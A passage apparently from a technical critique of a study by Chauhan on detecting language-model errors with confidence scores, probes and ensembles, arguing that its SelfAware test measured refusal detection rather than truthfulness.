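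Any function that combines these four numbers, whether a weighted average, a product or a neural network, gives both answers the same score because their inputs are the same. More training data can't change this. If 30 of every 1,000 answers with these scores are wrong, the best a combination can do is give all 1,000 a 97% chance of being correct, which is well calibrated but doesn't identify any of the 30 wrong answers.

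Real errors rarely match correct answers this exactly. Errors caused by associations with a subject come close, but probes could still detect some of them.

Chauhan looked for a case where every signal fails, using 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. The three models gave a definite answer to 88–93% of them. On GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True) scored 0.33. No ensemble exceeded 0.61 on any model. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.43 on Llama's last layer but 0.63 on layer 8, so layer 8 contained a weak signal that had disappeared by the last layer.

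This is weaker evidence of a universal blind spot than Chauhan suggests. A response counted as correct only if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know", so the test measured how well the scores separated refusals from answers, rather than true answers from false ones. Models can word a refusal in many ways, which lowers agreement and token probability for the responses that counted as correct. Llama gave only 36 such responses, and a search for the same phrases would have found them all.
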